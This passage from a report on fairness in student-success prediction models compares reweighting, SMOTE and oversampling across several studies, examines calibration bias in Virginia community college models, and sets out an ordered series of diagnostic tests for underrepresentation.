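Reweighting had its largest effect in Lin and Stinar's trial, reported in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*. They used random forests with default settings to predict who would pass a course in four small datasets, and compared male and female students. They averaged the results over five test sets. The table shows the statistical parity gap in percentage points, regardless of which group it favored.

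| Data | Students | No remedy | Reweighting | Disparate impact remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Harvard | 714 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Portuguese language | 649 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 395 | 27 | 4 | 2 |
| Higher education, end-of-term grades | 145 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the mathematics data, reweighting cut the gap from 27 points to 4. The average of the gaps in the two error rates fell by the same amount. With 395 students, chance alone would typically move such a gap by about 5 points, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. Reweighting also nearly closed the smaller gap in the Portuguese data. In the physics and higher education data there was little to correct, and the changes are too small to be meaningful.

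Both this trial and the national study used random forests, so the type of model can't fully explain their different results, but their starting points were very different. In the mathematics data, 57 percent of male students and 50 percent of female students passed, and the model's predictions widened that 7-point gap to 27 points. The model also predicted poorly, with a c-statistic of 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. When the inputs barely predict who will pass, most scores are close together, and a modest change in the odds can move many students across the cut-off. The students in the national study had more informative records, so fewer of them were close enough to the cut-off for the weights to change their predictions.

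This result also weakens the idea that weights hardly affect forests with tiny leaves, since Lin and Stinar used default settings that allow such leaves. The weights may have acted mainly by changing how the trees split the data, which could have a large effect in a small, noisy dataset but little effect in a large one.

Even in these data, fairness figures can mislead when read without accuracy figures. The disparate impact remover left the smallest gap in mathematics, 2 points, but it ranked students worse than guessing would, with a c-statistic of 0.44. Reweighting left a slightly larger gap than the remover did, but it slightly improved the ranking of students. In the higher education data, however, the c-statistic fell from 0.77 to 0.60 after reweighting, though the drop may be partly due to chance because there were only 145 students.

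The trial produced a puzzling result similar to the one with the meta fair classifier. In the physics data, the disparate impact remover raised the c-statistic from 0.63 to 0.89, even though it works by removing information from the inputs. Lin and Stinar report the gain but don't explain it.

Lin and Stinar also measured how much each method altered the distributions of the inputs. On average, reweighting altered them more than the other methods, because it changes how much each student counts. They found no relationship between the amount of change and the reduction in bias, so an analyst can't use the amount of change to tell whether a method has worked.

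### Balancing outcomes is different from balancing groups

Researchers use "balancing" for several procedures, only some of which resemble reweighting by group and outcome. Ordinary class balancing evens out the numbers of successful and unsuccessful students without regard to group. Sha, Raković and colleagues (2022) examined this procedure as a possible remedy for bias in educational predictions in *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias for Predictive Tasks*. In principle, it should do little to narrow a gap between groups, because it multiplies every student's predicted odds of success by about the same factor.

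Lin and Stinar's results fit that expectation. They tested SMOTE, a common method that creates artificial records of the rarer outcome by blending the records of similar real students, and Fair-SMOTE, which balances groups as well as outcomes.

| Data | No remedy | SMOTE | Fair-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Harvard | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Portuguese language | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 27 | 32 | 24 |
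| Higher education, end-of-term grades | 3 | 23 | 3 |

SMOTE widened the parity gap in three datasets and left it unchanged in the fourth. Fair-SMOTE made little difference in any of them. It isn't clear why Fair-SMOTE did so much worse than reweighting, since both take group and outcome into account. The artificial students it generates may not resemble real ones closely enough in datasets this small.

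Lin and Stinar nevertheless count SMOTE among the methods that reduced bias in the mathematics data. They use a different measure, disparate impact, which divides one group's rate of predicted success by the other's. That ratio fell from 3.47 to 2.48, where 1 would be perfectly fair. When both groups' rates rise, the ratio between them can fall even as the difference grows. If a model predicts success for 10 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other, the difference is 25 points and the ratio is 3.5. If the rates rise to 25 and 60 percent, the difference grows to 35 points and the ratio falls to 2.4. The difference is the more useful measure for a college that wants to know how many students the disparity affects.

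### Which groups to balance

An analyst also has to decide which characteristics to balance. Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, tested several choices by duplicating randomly chosen records, which has much the same effect as giving them more weight. They used students' behavior in online learning activities to train neural networks to identify those who needed help. They counted needing help as the positive outcome, so their false negatives, the struggling students whom the model missed, are false positives here.

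One dataset came from 264 middle-school students who played TugLet, a game about the relative strength of tug-of-war teams, and then took a test. The model missed 70 percent of struggling boys and 53 percent of struggling girls, and the gap between the two schools was about as large. Group size can't explain these gaps, because the students were almost evenly divided between boys and girls and between the schools.

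| Characteristics balanced | Gap between genders | Gap between schools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 points | 16 points |
| Gender and outcome | 15 points | 9 points |
| School and outcome | 14 points | 0 points |
| Gender, school and outcome | 8 points | 5 points |
| Type of behavior in the game | 9 points | 10 points |

The second and third rows of results are the closest to ordinary reweighting. Balancing by school and outcome eliminated the gap between the schools, but balancing by gender and outcome hardly changed the gap between genders. Balancing by gender and outcome also nearly halved the gap between schools, which it was not meant to correct. Chance probably had a lot to do with both results.

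The other dataset covered 191 undergraduates in a linear algebra course at a European university, where students watched videos and took quizzes before class. About a third were women. The model missed 56 percent of the women who needed help and 43 percent of the men. Its miss rate also differed by 16 points between students with high school diplomas from different countries. Balancing by gender reduced the gender gap from 13 points to 7 but widened the country gap to 26. Balancing by gender and country together reduced both gaps to 2 points. Balancing by country and outcome, which most resembles reweighting, did little.

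This is a reason to be careful about correcting for race alone, because giving one group more weight changes the mix of other characteristics in the training data. For instance, if most of the successful Black students in a college's records are women, giving those students more weight also increases the influence of women, and checking only racial gaps would not reveal the effect on gender gaps.

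Cock and colleagues propose balancing the data by how students study instead of by demographic group. They sorted students into types by study habits, such as working regularly or keeping up with the schedule, and duplicated records from the rarer types. In the algebra course, this reduced the gender gap from 13 points to 1 and the country gap from 16 to 9. They argue that demographic balancing works only when members of a group share behavior that is too rare in the training data, so it makes sense to balance the behavior directly. The method requires no data on race or gender, but a college without such data couldn't check whether the method had reduced the gaps.

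These figures are probably too favorable. For each choice of characteristics, Cock and colleagues tried several duplication schemes and reported the one with the smallest gaps, measured on the same results they published. Some schemes would have looked good by luck. The numbers of students were also very small. If women in the algebra course failed at the average rate of 42 percent, only about 28 of them needed help, and the original gender gap of 13 points amounts to about four women. Across the ten test sets, the rate at which the model missed struggling women had a standard deviation of 38 points.

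The result also depends on which error the researchers count. Cock and colleagues chose their schemes to equalize the rates at which the model missed struggling students. In the algebra course, balancing by behavior almost equalized these rates for men and women, but it substantially widened the gender gap in how often the model predicted failure for students who would pass. That change would make the model less fair by the equal opportunity measure, which many studies of racial bias emphasize.

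### Very small groups

Balancing is riskiest when some combinations of group and outcome contain very few students. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset of undergraduates, of whom 50 percent had graduated, 32 percent had dropped out and 18 percent were still enrolled. The article is mainly about measurement. They argue that reducing three outcomes to two usually makes fairness measures understate unfairness, which is what they mean by "underestimation". But they also fitted random forests with and without oversampling, so their results show what balancing did.

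The researchers generated artificial students until every combination of group and outcome had the same number of students. This changes the data more than reweighting does, since reweighting equalizes success rates across groups but leaves each group's share of the data alone. The next table compares students who had the same real outcome. It shows the largest difference between groups in how often the model predicted each outcome for those students.

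| Groups compared | Without oversampling | With oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 15 points | 17 points |
| International and other students | 42 points | 36 points |
| Four combinations of gender and international status | 61 points | 90 points |

Oversampling made little difference to the gap between men and women and slightly reduced the gap for international students. When the researchers combined gender and international status, the gap rose from 61 points to 90. Overall accuracy fell from 77 to 75 percent.

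The 90-point gap is not strong evidence that oversampling did harm. International men made up 0.7 percent of the students, so a test set of 400 would include about three, of whom perhaps one would have graduated. The model's success rate for international men who graduated would then be either 0 or 100 percent. Because the measure reports the largest difference between any two groups, that one student can push it close to its maximum.

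The results for a simpler model, which predicted only whether a student had graduated, were steadier but no more encouraging. The largest gap in its error rates stayed at about 10 points between men and women, and rose from 18 to 22 points for international students and from 48 to 50 for the four combinations. But the gap in predicted graduation rates between the four combinations fell from 45 to 32 points, so a college that looked only at statistical parity would have judged the oversampling a success.

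## How can one test whether underrepresentation is causing the bias?

If reweighting fails to reduce the bias, that is only weak evidence that underrepresentation isn't the cause. Gándara and colleagues reasoned that if giving extra weight to successful minority students barely helped a random forest, having too few of them could not be a key source of its errors. That follows only if reweighting would have reduced the bias had underrepresentation been the cause, and there is often little reason to expect that.

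### Why a failed reweighting proves little

Even if the bias comes from the group's small share of the data, reweighting can't remove the errors that chance causes in a small sample, because it adds no students. If half of all successful Black students have some characteristic, the share in a sample of 20 would typically differ by chance from half by 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points in a sample of 100. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this point in *Representation Matters*. Sampling more students from the group and weighting each less usually gives the same result on average as putting a heavy weight on a few, with less random error.

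If successes are missing from the training data, the right weights can appear to make the model worse, because the test records lack the same successes. In the earlier example of two colleges with identical records, the first college might abandon a correct weight for this reason.

Some models barely respond to weights, whatever the cause of the bias. Rolf and colleagues weighted students by group and found little effect on a random forest that predicted who would earn a certificate in online courses from Harvard and MIT. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved that some very flexible models end up almost the same with or without weights if trained until they fit every example. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted fitting.) The proof covers both fixed weights and weights that change during training.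 *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication of Byrd and Lipton's work, reached the same conclusion they did.

The national study's results give a reason to doubt the inference. Reweighting worked better with logistic regression than with the random forest, and a shortage of successful minority students can't explain that difference, because both models were trained on data from the same students.

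A successful reweighting would not settle the matter either, because the standard weights can narrow a gap even when no successes are missing.

The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes Rzepka's study of three kinds of model that predicted dropout among more than 52,000 online learners. Oversampling minority groups did not reduce bias and may have made it worse for some groups. Grazioso and colleagues also got disappointing results from oversampling and concluded that the data needed more advanced preprocessing, a very different lesson from the one Gándara and colleagues drew.

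Whether a trial counts as a success can also depend on the fairness measure. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) proves that one combination of balanced data and restrictions on the model guarantees statistical parity but not predictive parity, which requires students with the same prediction to succeed at the same rate in each group.

Gándara and Anahideh later offered another explanation, that biased predictions result from lasting gaps in outcomes between racial groups combined with differences in how widely performance varies within each group. To choose between the explanations, an analyst needs tests that would give different results depending on which is true.

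### The Virginia data and models

Bird and colleagues ran several such tests on records from Virginia's 23 community colleges. The detailed figures below come from their 2023 working paper, and their 2025 article revised some of the results. They built two models.

| | Course model | Degree model |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Grade of A, B or C | Degree or certificate from a Virginia community college within six years |
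| Training data | 4.4 million course enrollments, 2014–2018 | 323,182 students who first enrolled in 2007–2012 |
| Test data | 754,209 course enrollments, 2019 | 62,618 students who first enrolled in 2012–2013 |
| Number of inputs | 287 | 294 |
| Success rate of White students | 79.8% | 39.2% |
| Success rate of Black students | 69.4% | 22.4% |

Both models are logistic regressions, and the basic versions leave out race. The inputs include grades, credits earned and program of study. The course model also uses facts about the course and the instructor, such as the average grade the instructor gives. Random forests gave broadly similar results.

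Gándara and colleagues tested on a random fifth of the same cohort, but testing on later students is closer to real use. For the degree model, Bird and colleagues also cut off each student's record at a random point, so that the records resembled those of currently enrolled students, many of whom are in their first or second term.

### Measuring calibration by swapping students

A college with an early warning system mostly needs to know whether students with the same score are equally likely to succeed. To measure this, Bird and colleagues simulated a fairer list of flagged students, following a method Obermeyer and colleagues used in health care. They first flagged everyone below a cut-off, such as the lowest 30 percent of scores. If the flagged Black students had succeeded less often than the flagged White students, they added the lowest-scoring Black student not yet on the list and removed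 the highest-scoring White student on it. They repeated this until the two success rates matched. The more students they had to swap, the greater the bias. The method requires knowing who succeeded, so a college can't use it to correct current predictions.

With the cut-off at 30 percent, 47.2 percent of the Black students flagged by the course model passed, compared with 53.8 percent of the White students. When the model flagged only the lowest tenth, removing the bias meant flagging 23 percent more Black students and 14 percent fewer White students. This raised the share of all Black students who were flagged from 14.1 to 17.3 percent. The course model therefore overestimated Black students' chances of passing, and some would have missed help that went to White students at lower risk.

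The degree model's bias depended heavily on the cut-off. Removing the bias meant flagging more than 20 percent more Black students when the model flagged the lowest fifth, but only 4.4 percent more when it flagged the lowest half. In the published article, Bird and colleagues report that this bias was over five times as large for the lowest tenth as for the lowest half. The course model showed the reverse pattern, with more bias in the lowest half.

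The swapping method compares the average success rates of all flagged students, not of students with the same score. This weakness matters most for the degree model. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model flags 100 White students and 100 Black students. Among the White students, 50 have a 10 percent chance of success and 50 have a 30 percent chance, so 20 succeed on average. Among the Black students, 80 have a 10 percent chance and 20 have a 30 percent chance, so 14 succeed on average. The method would start swapping students, even though the same score means the same chance of success in both groups.

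This can't fully explain the course model's bias, because Black students succeeded less often than White students at nearly every score level. But in the degree model, the groups' success rates were much closer at low and middle scores, and Black students were heavily concentrated in the lowest tenth. Some of the measured bias, perhaps much of it, may reflect that concentration.

### Error rates pointed the other way

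A college that looked only at error rates would have concluded that both models were too pessimistic about Black students. Bird and colleagues predicted success for students whose model score was above the average success rate in the training data, which was 75.4 percent for courses and 34.0 percent for degrees. The false negative rates below can be calculated from the other figures they report.

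| | Course model, White | Course model, Black | Degree model, White | Degree model, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 14% | 21% | 20% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 48% | 40% | 16% | 9% |
| C-statistic | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Among students who succeeded, both models wrongly predicted failure more often for Black students. Among those who did not, both wrongly predicted success more often for White students. Gándara and colleagues found the same pattern nationally.

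The two findings are compatible. Black students had lower scores on average, so more of the successful ones fell below the cut-off. But among students with the same score, Black students succeeded less often, so their scores were too high. Raising Black students' scores would reduce their false negative rate but worsen calibration, and lowering them would do the opposite. An analyst therefore has to choose which bias to explain before looking for its cause. Bird and colleagues chose calibration because a college with limited help to offer has to decide who is at greatest risk.

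### What the Virginia tests found

To test whether Black students' small share of the training data was causing the bias, Bird and colleagues randomly removed non-Black students until the two groups were the same size. The course model's calibration bias hardly changed. The degree model's bias increased for the students at greatest risk and changed little at higher cut-offs. Duplicating Black students' records or giving them more weight produced very similar results. Bird and colleagues concluded that underrepresentation was not the source of the bias.

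This evidence is stronger than a failed reweighting of a random forest, because weights do affect a logistic regression trained on so much data. But it only concerns underrepresentation in the sense of group size. Equalizing the size of the groups doesn't change each group's recorded success rate or restore missing successes. The basic models also leave out race. If a Black student is less likely to succeed than a White student with the same record, the score they share can't be right for both, regardless of how many students from each group are in the training data.

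A second approach was to add race as an input, which substantially reduced the calibration bias in the course model. The coefficient for being Black was −0.3 in log-odds, so Black students had about 26 percent lower odds of passing than otherwise similar students. In the degree model, the coefficient was only −0.03, which chance could easily explain, and adding race slightly increased the bias. The c-statistics barely changed in either model.

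Bird and colleagues also fitted separate models for Black and White students to test whether White students' patterns had outweighed those of Black students in the shared model. The patterns differed somewhat, with age the second most important predictor of passing a course for White students and the tenth for Black students. Yet a course model fitted only to Black students ranked them no better than the shared model did (a c-statistic of 0.778 against 0.777), and the same was true for degrees (0.880 in both cases). This is the study's best evidence that Black students' small share of the data did not cause the bias, because White students have no influence on a model trained only on Black students.

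Separate models reduced the calibration bias for courses but considerably increased it for degrees at most cut-offs. Much of that increase probably came from how the test selected students. Each model ranked only its own group, so exactly a tenth of Black students fell into the lowest tenth, whereas many more did in the shared model. The separate models therefore left out some high-risk Black students, whom the simulation then had to add back.

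Another possible cause was that Black and White students choose different courses and programs, so "success" means different things for each group. Bird and colleagues fitted separate models for the five most popular courses and the five most popular programs. The bias within courses was about the same as before, or slightly greater. The bias within programs varied more but was not generally smaller, though it nearly disappeared in one science program. Fitting separate models for the five largest colleges did not reduce the bias either.

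The clearest difference was between new and returning students. First-term students have no college grades or credits, so the models have much less information about them. Black students were 17 percent more likely than White students to have been enrolled for only one term in the course data, and 25 percent more likely in the degree data. The calibration bias among first-term students was more than double that among returning students, and fitting a separate model for each set of students reduced it only modestly. Bird and colleagues concluded that shorter records explain part of the bias.

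They also suggest that college records are inherently less informative about Black students' success. When they fitted the degree model to each group separately, the inputs explained 45 percent of the variation in outcomes for White students and 36 percent for Black students, by one common measure. In the course model, the same measure was slightly higher for Black students (22 percent against 21), but their c-statistic was still lower.

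Such figures also depend on how much students' chances of success vary within a group. If Black students' chances are more alike than other students', they will be harder to rank even when the inputs are equally informative.

None of these tests could detect biased grading. If instructors gave Black students lower grades for the same work, the course data would show lower odds of passing for Black students than for other students with the same record, just as the Virginia data do. The model would then appear to overestimate Black students' chances of passing, even if its predictions matched the grades they deserved.

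### Checking the records first

A college should therefore check that its recorded outcomes are correct before it experiments with the model, since every later test assumes they are. The first step is to compare the training data with a register of everyone who enrolled and their outcomes. For each group, the analyst counts the successful and unsuccessful students in the register, and how many of each are in the training data. Here is an invented example.

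| Students | In the register | In the training data | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, succeeded | 560 | 504 | 90% |
| White, did not succeed | 240 | 216 | 90% |
| Black, succeeded | 180 | 135 | 75% |
| Black, did not succeed | 120 | 108 | 90% |

The register shows success rates of 70 percent for White students and 60 percent for Black students. This gap is 10 points, but it is 14 points in the training data, so missing successes account for 4 of the 14 points. The correct weight for each student is 1 divided by the share of students of the same race and outcome who were kept in the training data. These weights multiply Black students' odds of success by 1.2 and leave White students' odds unchanged. The standard formula would raise Black students' odds by a factor of 1.87 relative to White students' odds, because it treats the whole 14-point gap as an error.

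The analyst should then repeat the count within bands of grades or credits, because a single weight works only if successes are missing at random. Counting blank entries by group also helps. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that fairness methods became much less effective when groups had different patterns of missing values. They recommend collecting the missing data in such cases instead of choosing a more complex model.

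The definition of success also needs checking. In the Virginia study, Bird and colleagues had National Student Clearinghouse records of degrees earned elsewhere, but their degree model counted only credentials from Virginia's community colleges, so a student who transferred early and earned a bachelor's degree could count as a failure. This definition makes sense if the colleges want to predict their own awards. A college that cares about graduation anywhere should recode those students as successes and see whether the racial gap changes.

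The next step is to audit the outcomes themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a health care algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for illness underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had lower spending than equally sick White patients. Bird and colleagues argue that they avoided this problem because they observed the actual outcome. Their argument is reasonable for degrees but less so for grades.

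A college could audit grades by drawing a random sample of passing and failing work from each group, removing the names and having other instructors grade it. Suppose the second graders pass 15 of every 100 failing papers by Black students and 5 of every 100 by White students, and overturn passing grades at the same rate in both groups. The original grades would then probably include more unfair failures among Black students. The sample has to include passing work because two graders often disagree even when neither is biased. The audit can't detect unfairness in the assignment itself, or discrimination that made a student's work worse.

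An easier check is to change the definition of success and refit the model. In Virginia, a D earned credit but counted as a failure in the course model. If the racial gap shrank a lot when a D counted as a pass, the college would need to examine who receives Ds and why. Ceccon and colleagues have begun to develop separate detectors for incorrect outcomes, for inputs that reveal group membership, and for underrepresentation, but they describe their combined "data bias profile" as a proof of concept.

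### Learning curves for each group

Once the outcomes look sound, an analyst can test whether the model has too few students from a group. Chen and colleagues recommend learning curves, which show how each group's error changes as the training set grows. The analyst sets aside at least a fifth of the students for testing, trains the model on random samples of increasing size and records the false negative and false positive rates for each group. Chen and colleagues averaged 50 repetitions at each size. They then fitted a curve of the form

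error = *α* × *n*^(−*β*) + *δ*,

where *n* is the number of training students from the group, *α* and *β* determine how quickly the error falls, and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose the false negative rate is 0.15 + 1.5/√*n* for White students and 0.20 + 1.5/√*n* for Black students, where *n* is the number of students from that group in the training data. A college that trains on 10,000 White students and 400 Black students would have rates of 16.5 and 27.5 percent, a gap of 11 points. Training on 10,000 Black students instead would lower their rate to 21.5 percent and the gap to 5 points. Underrepresentation therefore causes 6 of the 11 points, and the other 5 would remain at any sample size as long as the two groups were equally large.

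The remaining error *δ* can come from noise or from a model that is too simple. The analyst can tell them apart by repeating the test with a more flexible model. If *δ* falls, the first model was too simple.

Chen and colleagues found quite different curves in different datasets. In census data on income, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40 percent. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. When they predicted ratings from book reviews, the error was 60 percent higher for female authors than for male authors, and the curves suggested that more reviews of books by women might eliminate the gap.

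The estimate for unlimited data is the least reliable part of the method. Chen and colleagues warn that *δ* is hard to estimate because, at realistic sample sizes, the part of the error that shrinks with more data is usually larger than *δ*. A college can trust the measured part of the curve more. If the gap stops shrinking well before the full training set is used, adding a few thousand more students is unlikely to help.

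A learning curve built from one college's records is also informative only if new students would resemble the old ones. Rolf and colleagues studied a dataset of skin images collected by several medical studies and found that adding images from the largest study lowered the c-statistic on the other studies' images from 0.905 to 0.890. A college that adds records from other colleges could likewise make its predictions worse.

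### Changing the group's share

Learning curves change the total number of students as well as the number from each group. To isolate the effect of a group's share, Rolf and colleagues kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent. They set the size to the number of people available in the smaller group, trained a new model on each mix and repeated the experiment ten times. If a group's error falls as its share rises, underrepresentation is at least part of the problem.

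In two image datasets, overall error rose sharply when one group was nearly absent from the training data, but it was similar across a wide range of other mixes. The mix of groups had less effect on overall error in the online course, income and book review data. Error within a group could change considerably even when overall error did not, so the analyst has to plot each group's error separately. Reweighting helped most when one group was very scarce, and it helped less as that group's share grew.

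A small group may need a larger share of the training data than its share of the student body. Rolf and colleagues worked out which mix minimizes overall error, assuming that each group's error follows a curve similar to those above. If the groups differ only in size and the part of the error that shrinks with more data is proportional to 1/*n*, the best share for each group is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group that makes up a fifth of the students should then make up a third of the training data. Its share should be larger because, when the training data matches the population, adding a student from the smaller group reduces overall error more than adding one from the larger group.

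But a college should not use a small pilot to calculate the ideal mix of groups in its training data. Rolf and colleagues used pilots of 5,000 book reviews to estimate which mix of two genres, in a future training set of 40,000, would minimize the larger of the two genres' errors. Across ten random pilots, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 percent.

Some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on images or text and trained them further on 11 mixes of two groups, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. A model that read chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. But a model that identified skin lesions was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from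 one source when its further training included none from that source.

Alloula and colleagues then checked which groups benefited. They found no consistent link between how much a group benefited and its scarcity in the original training data, how poorly the original model did on it, or how unequal its numbers of positive and negative outcomes were. Groups tended to benefit more when the model's internal representation separated them clearly, which suggests that a larger share matters when the model has to learn something different about a group. The result comes from large pretrained models and may not carry over to a logistic regression on student records, but it is still a reason to run the experiment rather than assume that the smallest group would gain the most.

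### Hiding and adding variables

If adding more students to the training data does not reduce the bias, the inputs may contain too little information about the group. The Virginia comparison of first-term and returning students suggests this, but those students differ in more than the length of their records. Students who drop out after one term never become returning students, so the calibration bias might be smaller among returning students even if their grades added no useful information.

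A cleaner test uses only returning students. The analyst fits one model with their college grades and credits and another without them, then compares the two models' racial gaps on the same test students. If leaving out these variables roughly doubles the gap, missing information probably explains most of the difference that Bird and colleagues found. If the gap stays the same, the difference more likely comes from which students return. The test takes little effort because the college already has the data.

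Adding information about students takes more work. Bird and colleagues suggest high school transcripts, surveys of new students and activity in online course systems. Chen and colleagues advise first finding the kinds of students for whom the gap is largest, then asking what the records leave out about them. A college might find, for example, that most of the gap occurs among part-time students, and survey a few hundred of them about their working hours. It should then compare models with and without the new variable on only the students who answered, since they may differ from those who didn't.

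If adding the new variable narrows the gap, missing information was part of the cause. If the gap doesn't narrow, that shows only that this variable was not the one needed. The gap can widen if the variable is more informative about White students, as parents' income was in the earlier example.

### The order of the tests

The table starts with checks on the records because errors there would distort the results of every later test. Tests that reuse existing data come before those that require new data, and reweighting comes last because its result is hard to interpret without the others. A college that buys its predictions from a vendor can do the first two checks itself, and can measure calibration and error rates if the vendor supplies the raw scores. The remaining tests require the vendor to refit the model or the college to build a comparable one.

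| Test | Cause it detects | Result that would show it | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the training data with a full register | Missing successes | The data include a smaller share of the minority group's successes than of its failures, and other groups show no such difference | Errors in the register, or incorrect outcomes |
| 2. Audit the recorded outcomes | Successes recorded as failures | Blind regrading overturns more of the minority group's failures | Unfair assignments, or discrimination that lowered real performance |
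| 3. Add race as an input | Unrecorded factors that differ by race | The calibration gap closes | Biased grading, which has the same effect |
| 4. Fit separate models by race | Majority patterns that drown out the minority's | The minority group's c-statistic rises | The same problem in a group too small to support its own model |
| 5. Plot learning curves by group | Too few students from the group | The gap is still shrinking at the full sample size | Missing information or too simple a model, which may explain the rest of the gap |
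| 6. Vary the group's share at a fixed sample size | Small group share | The group's error falls as its share rises | Other causes that operate at the same time |
| 7. Hide existing variables, then add new ones | Too little information about the group | The gap widens when variables are hidden or narrows when they are added | Other variables that nobody has measured |
| 8. Reweight by group and outcome | None by itself | A change in the gap shows only that the model responds to weights | Any of the causes above |

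## Who gains and who loses when the weights are applied?

Reweighting raises the predicted success of some students and lowers that of others. Whether a change helps a student depends on how the college uses the predictions. A higher score helps an applicant for admission, but it can keep a struggling student out of a support program. AERA's press release on the national study makes a similar point about biased models, which could lead a college to reject minority applicants or give minority students extra support.

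### The same students in admissions and in a support program

In the invented cohort, weighting a model that includes race has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for Black students from 50 to 37 percent and raising it for White students from 50 to 54 percent. Suppose that 30 of the 200 Black students have a real chance of success between 37 and 50 percent, and 40 of the 800 White students have a real chance between 50 and 54 percent. The weights change the predictions for only these 70 students.

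| Students | Number | Would succeed | Would not succeed | Prediction without weights | Prediction with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, real chance 37–50% | 30 | 13 | 17 | failure | success |
| White, real chance 50–54% | 40 | 21 | 19 | success | failure |

Suppose first that these students are applicants and the college admits everyone it expects to succeed. With the weights, it admits 30 more Black applicants, 13 of whom will graduate. It is less clear whether the other 17 benefit, since they may leave with debt and no degree, and the model does not predict what they would have done instead. The college also turns away 40 more White applicants, 21 of whom would have graduated.

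If the students have already enrolled and the college offers tutoring to everyone it expects to fail, the same 30 Black students lose the offer of tutoring, including 17 who will fail without help. The 40 White students gain it, although 21 of them would have succeeded without it.

The weights change the error rates in the same way whether the predictions are used for admissions or tutoring. Among the 112 successful Black students, 13 fewer have a wrong prediction, so the false negative rate falls by 12 percentage points. Among the 88 unsuccessful ones, 17 more have a wrong prediction, so the false positive rate rises by 19 points. As a result, fewer applicants who would succeed are denied a place, but more struggling students miss out on tutoring. A college that tracked only false negatives would see progress for Black students in both cases. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage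 points, because the weights add just six wrong predictions among 1,000 students.

Many support programs have room for a fixed number of students and start with the lowest scores, so a student's rank determines whether they get help. The weights double Black students' predicted odds of success relative to White students'. A Black student with a 30 percent chance of success therefore gets the same score as a White student with a 46 percent chance. If the program fills up near that score, it will help some White students who are at much lower risk than some of the Black students it leaves out.

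### When the model already overrates Black students

The damage could be greater in a model that already overestimates Black students' chances, such as the course model that Bird and colleagues built in Virginia. Giving extra weight to successful Black students would probably raise Black students' predicted scores further and leave even more struggling students without help.

The Virginia course data give a rough estimate of the effect. At the pass rates in those data, the standard formula would multiply Black students' predicted odds of passing by 1.74 relative to White students' odds in a model that includes race. Black students' actual odds of passing were about 26 percent lower than those of otherwise similar students, but the weighted model would predict odds about 29 percent higher.

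This is an inference, because the weights that Bird and colleagues tested applied to all Black students' records, whatever the outcome. Their basic models also left out race, so the harm would probably have been smaller. The inference also assumes that instructors graded Black students fairly.

The same overestimate would benefit Black students if the college used the scores to give out rewards. Bird and colleagues give the example of an honors program or extra financial aid for students with the highest predicted chances of earning a degree. Among high-scoring students, too, Black students succeeded less often than White students with similar scores, so they would be more likely to be selected than if the scores were accurate. Reweighting would probably increase that advantage.

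### Which group bears the new errors

White students in the cohort lose less per person than Black students gain or lose, depending on the use. Ionescu and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds of simulations to show how such changes depend on each group's size and base rate. For each combination of size and base rate, each round used 10,000 simulated people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. One group made up 20 or 50 percent of these people and had a base rate of about 7, 10 or 13.5 percent, compared with 10 percent in the other group.

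They fitted six kinds of model with and without weights. If the event stands for success, a missed event is what this report calls a false negative.

When the groups had the same event rate, the weights changed the false negative rates in logistic regression by no more than 0.1 points. When the event rates differed, the weights lowered the false negative rate for the group with the lower event rate and raised it for the other group. This table shows the increase for the group with the higher event rate.

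| Size of the group with more events | Its event rate | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed events per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the people | 13.5% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10% | 2.0 points | 20 |

The last row is closest to the case of Black and White students, because the smaller group has the lower event rate. The minority's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0. But the majority was four times as large and had a higher event rate, so in a population of 10,000, the model would correctly predict about 16 more events in the minority and miss about 16 more in the majority.

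The first row is more worrying because the smaller group's false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent. This rise accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in the gap between the groups, so reporting only the gap would make the result look like an improvement. The decision tree had almost no gap in this case before weighting, and the weights created one of 4.3 points. Across all six models, the weights raised the false negative rate by 3.9 to 6.2 points when the group with more events was the minority, and by 1.4 to 2.3 points when it was the majority.

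The formula moves every group toward the overall rate, so a group's base rate determines whether its rate rises or falls, and group sizes determine how the groups share the adjustment. In the cohort, changing only the mix of students while keeping each group's success rate would have these effects.

| Black share of the cohort | Equivalent cut-off for Black students | Equivalent cut-off for White students |
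|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 54% |
| 50% | 42% | 59% |
| 80% | 47% | 64% |

Two colleges with identical success rates could therefore give the same Black student different predictions because one enrolls more Black students. Being in a small group is not a disadvantage in itself. Asian students were a small group in the national sample, but they earned degrees at nearly the same rate as White students, so weights calculated separately for each group would lower both groups' odds by similar amounts.

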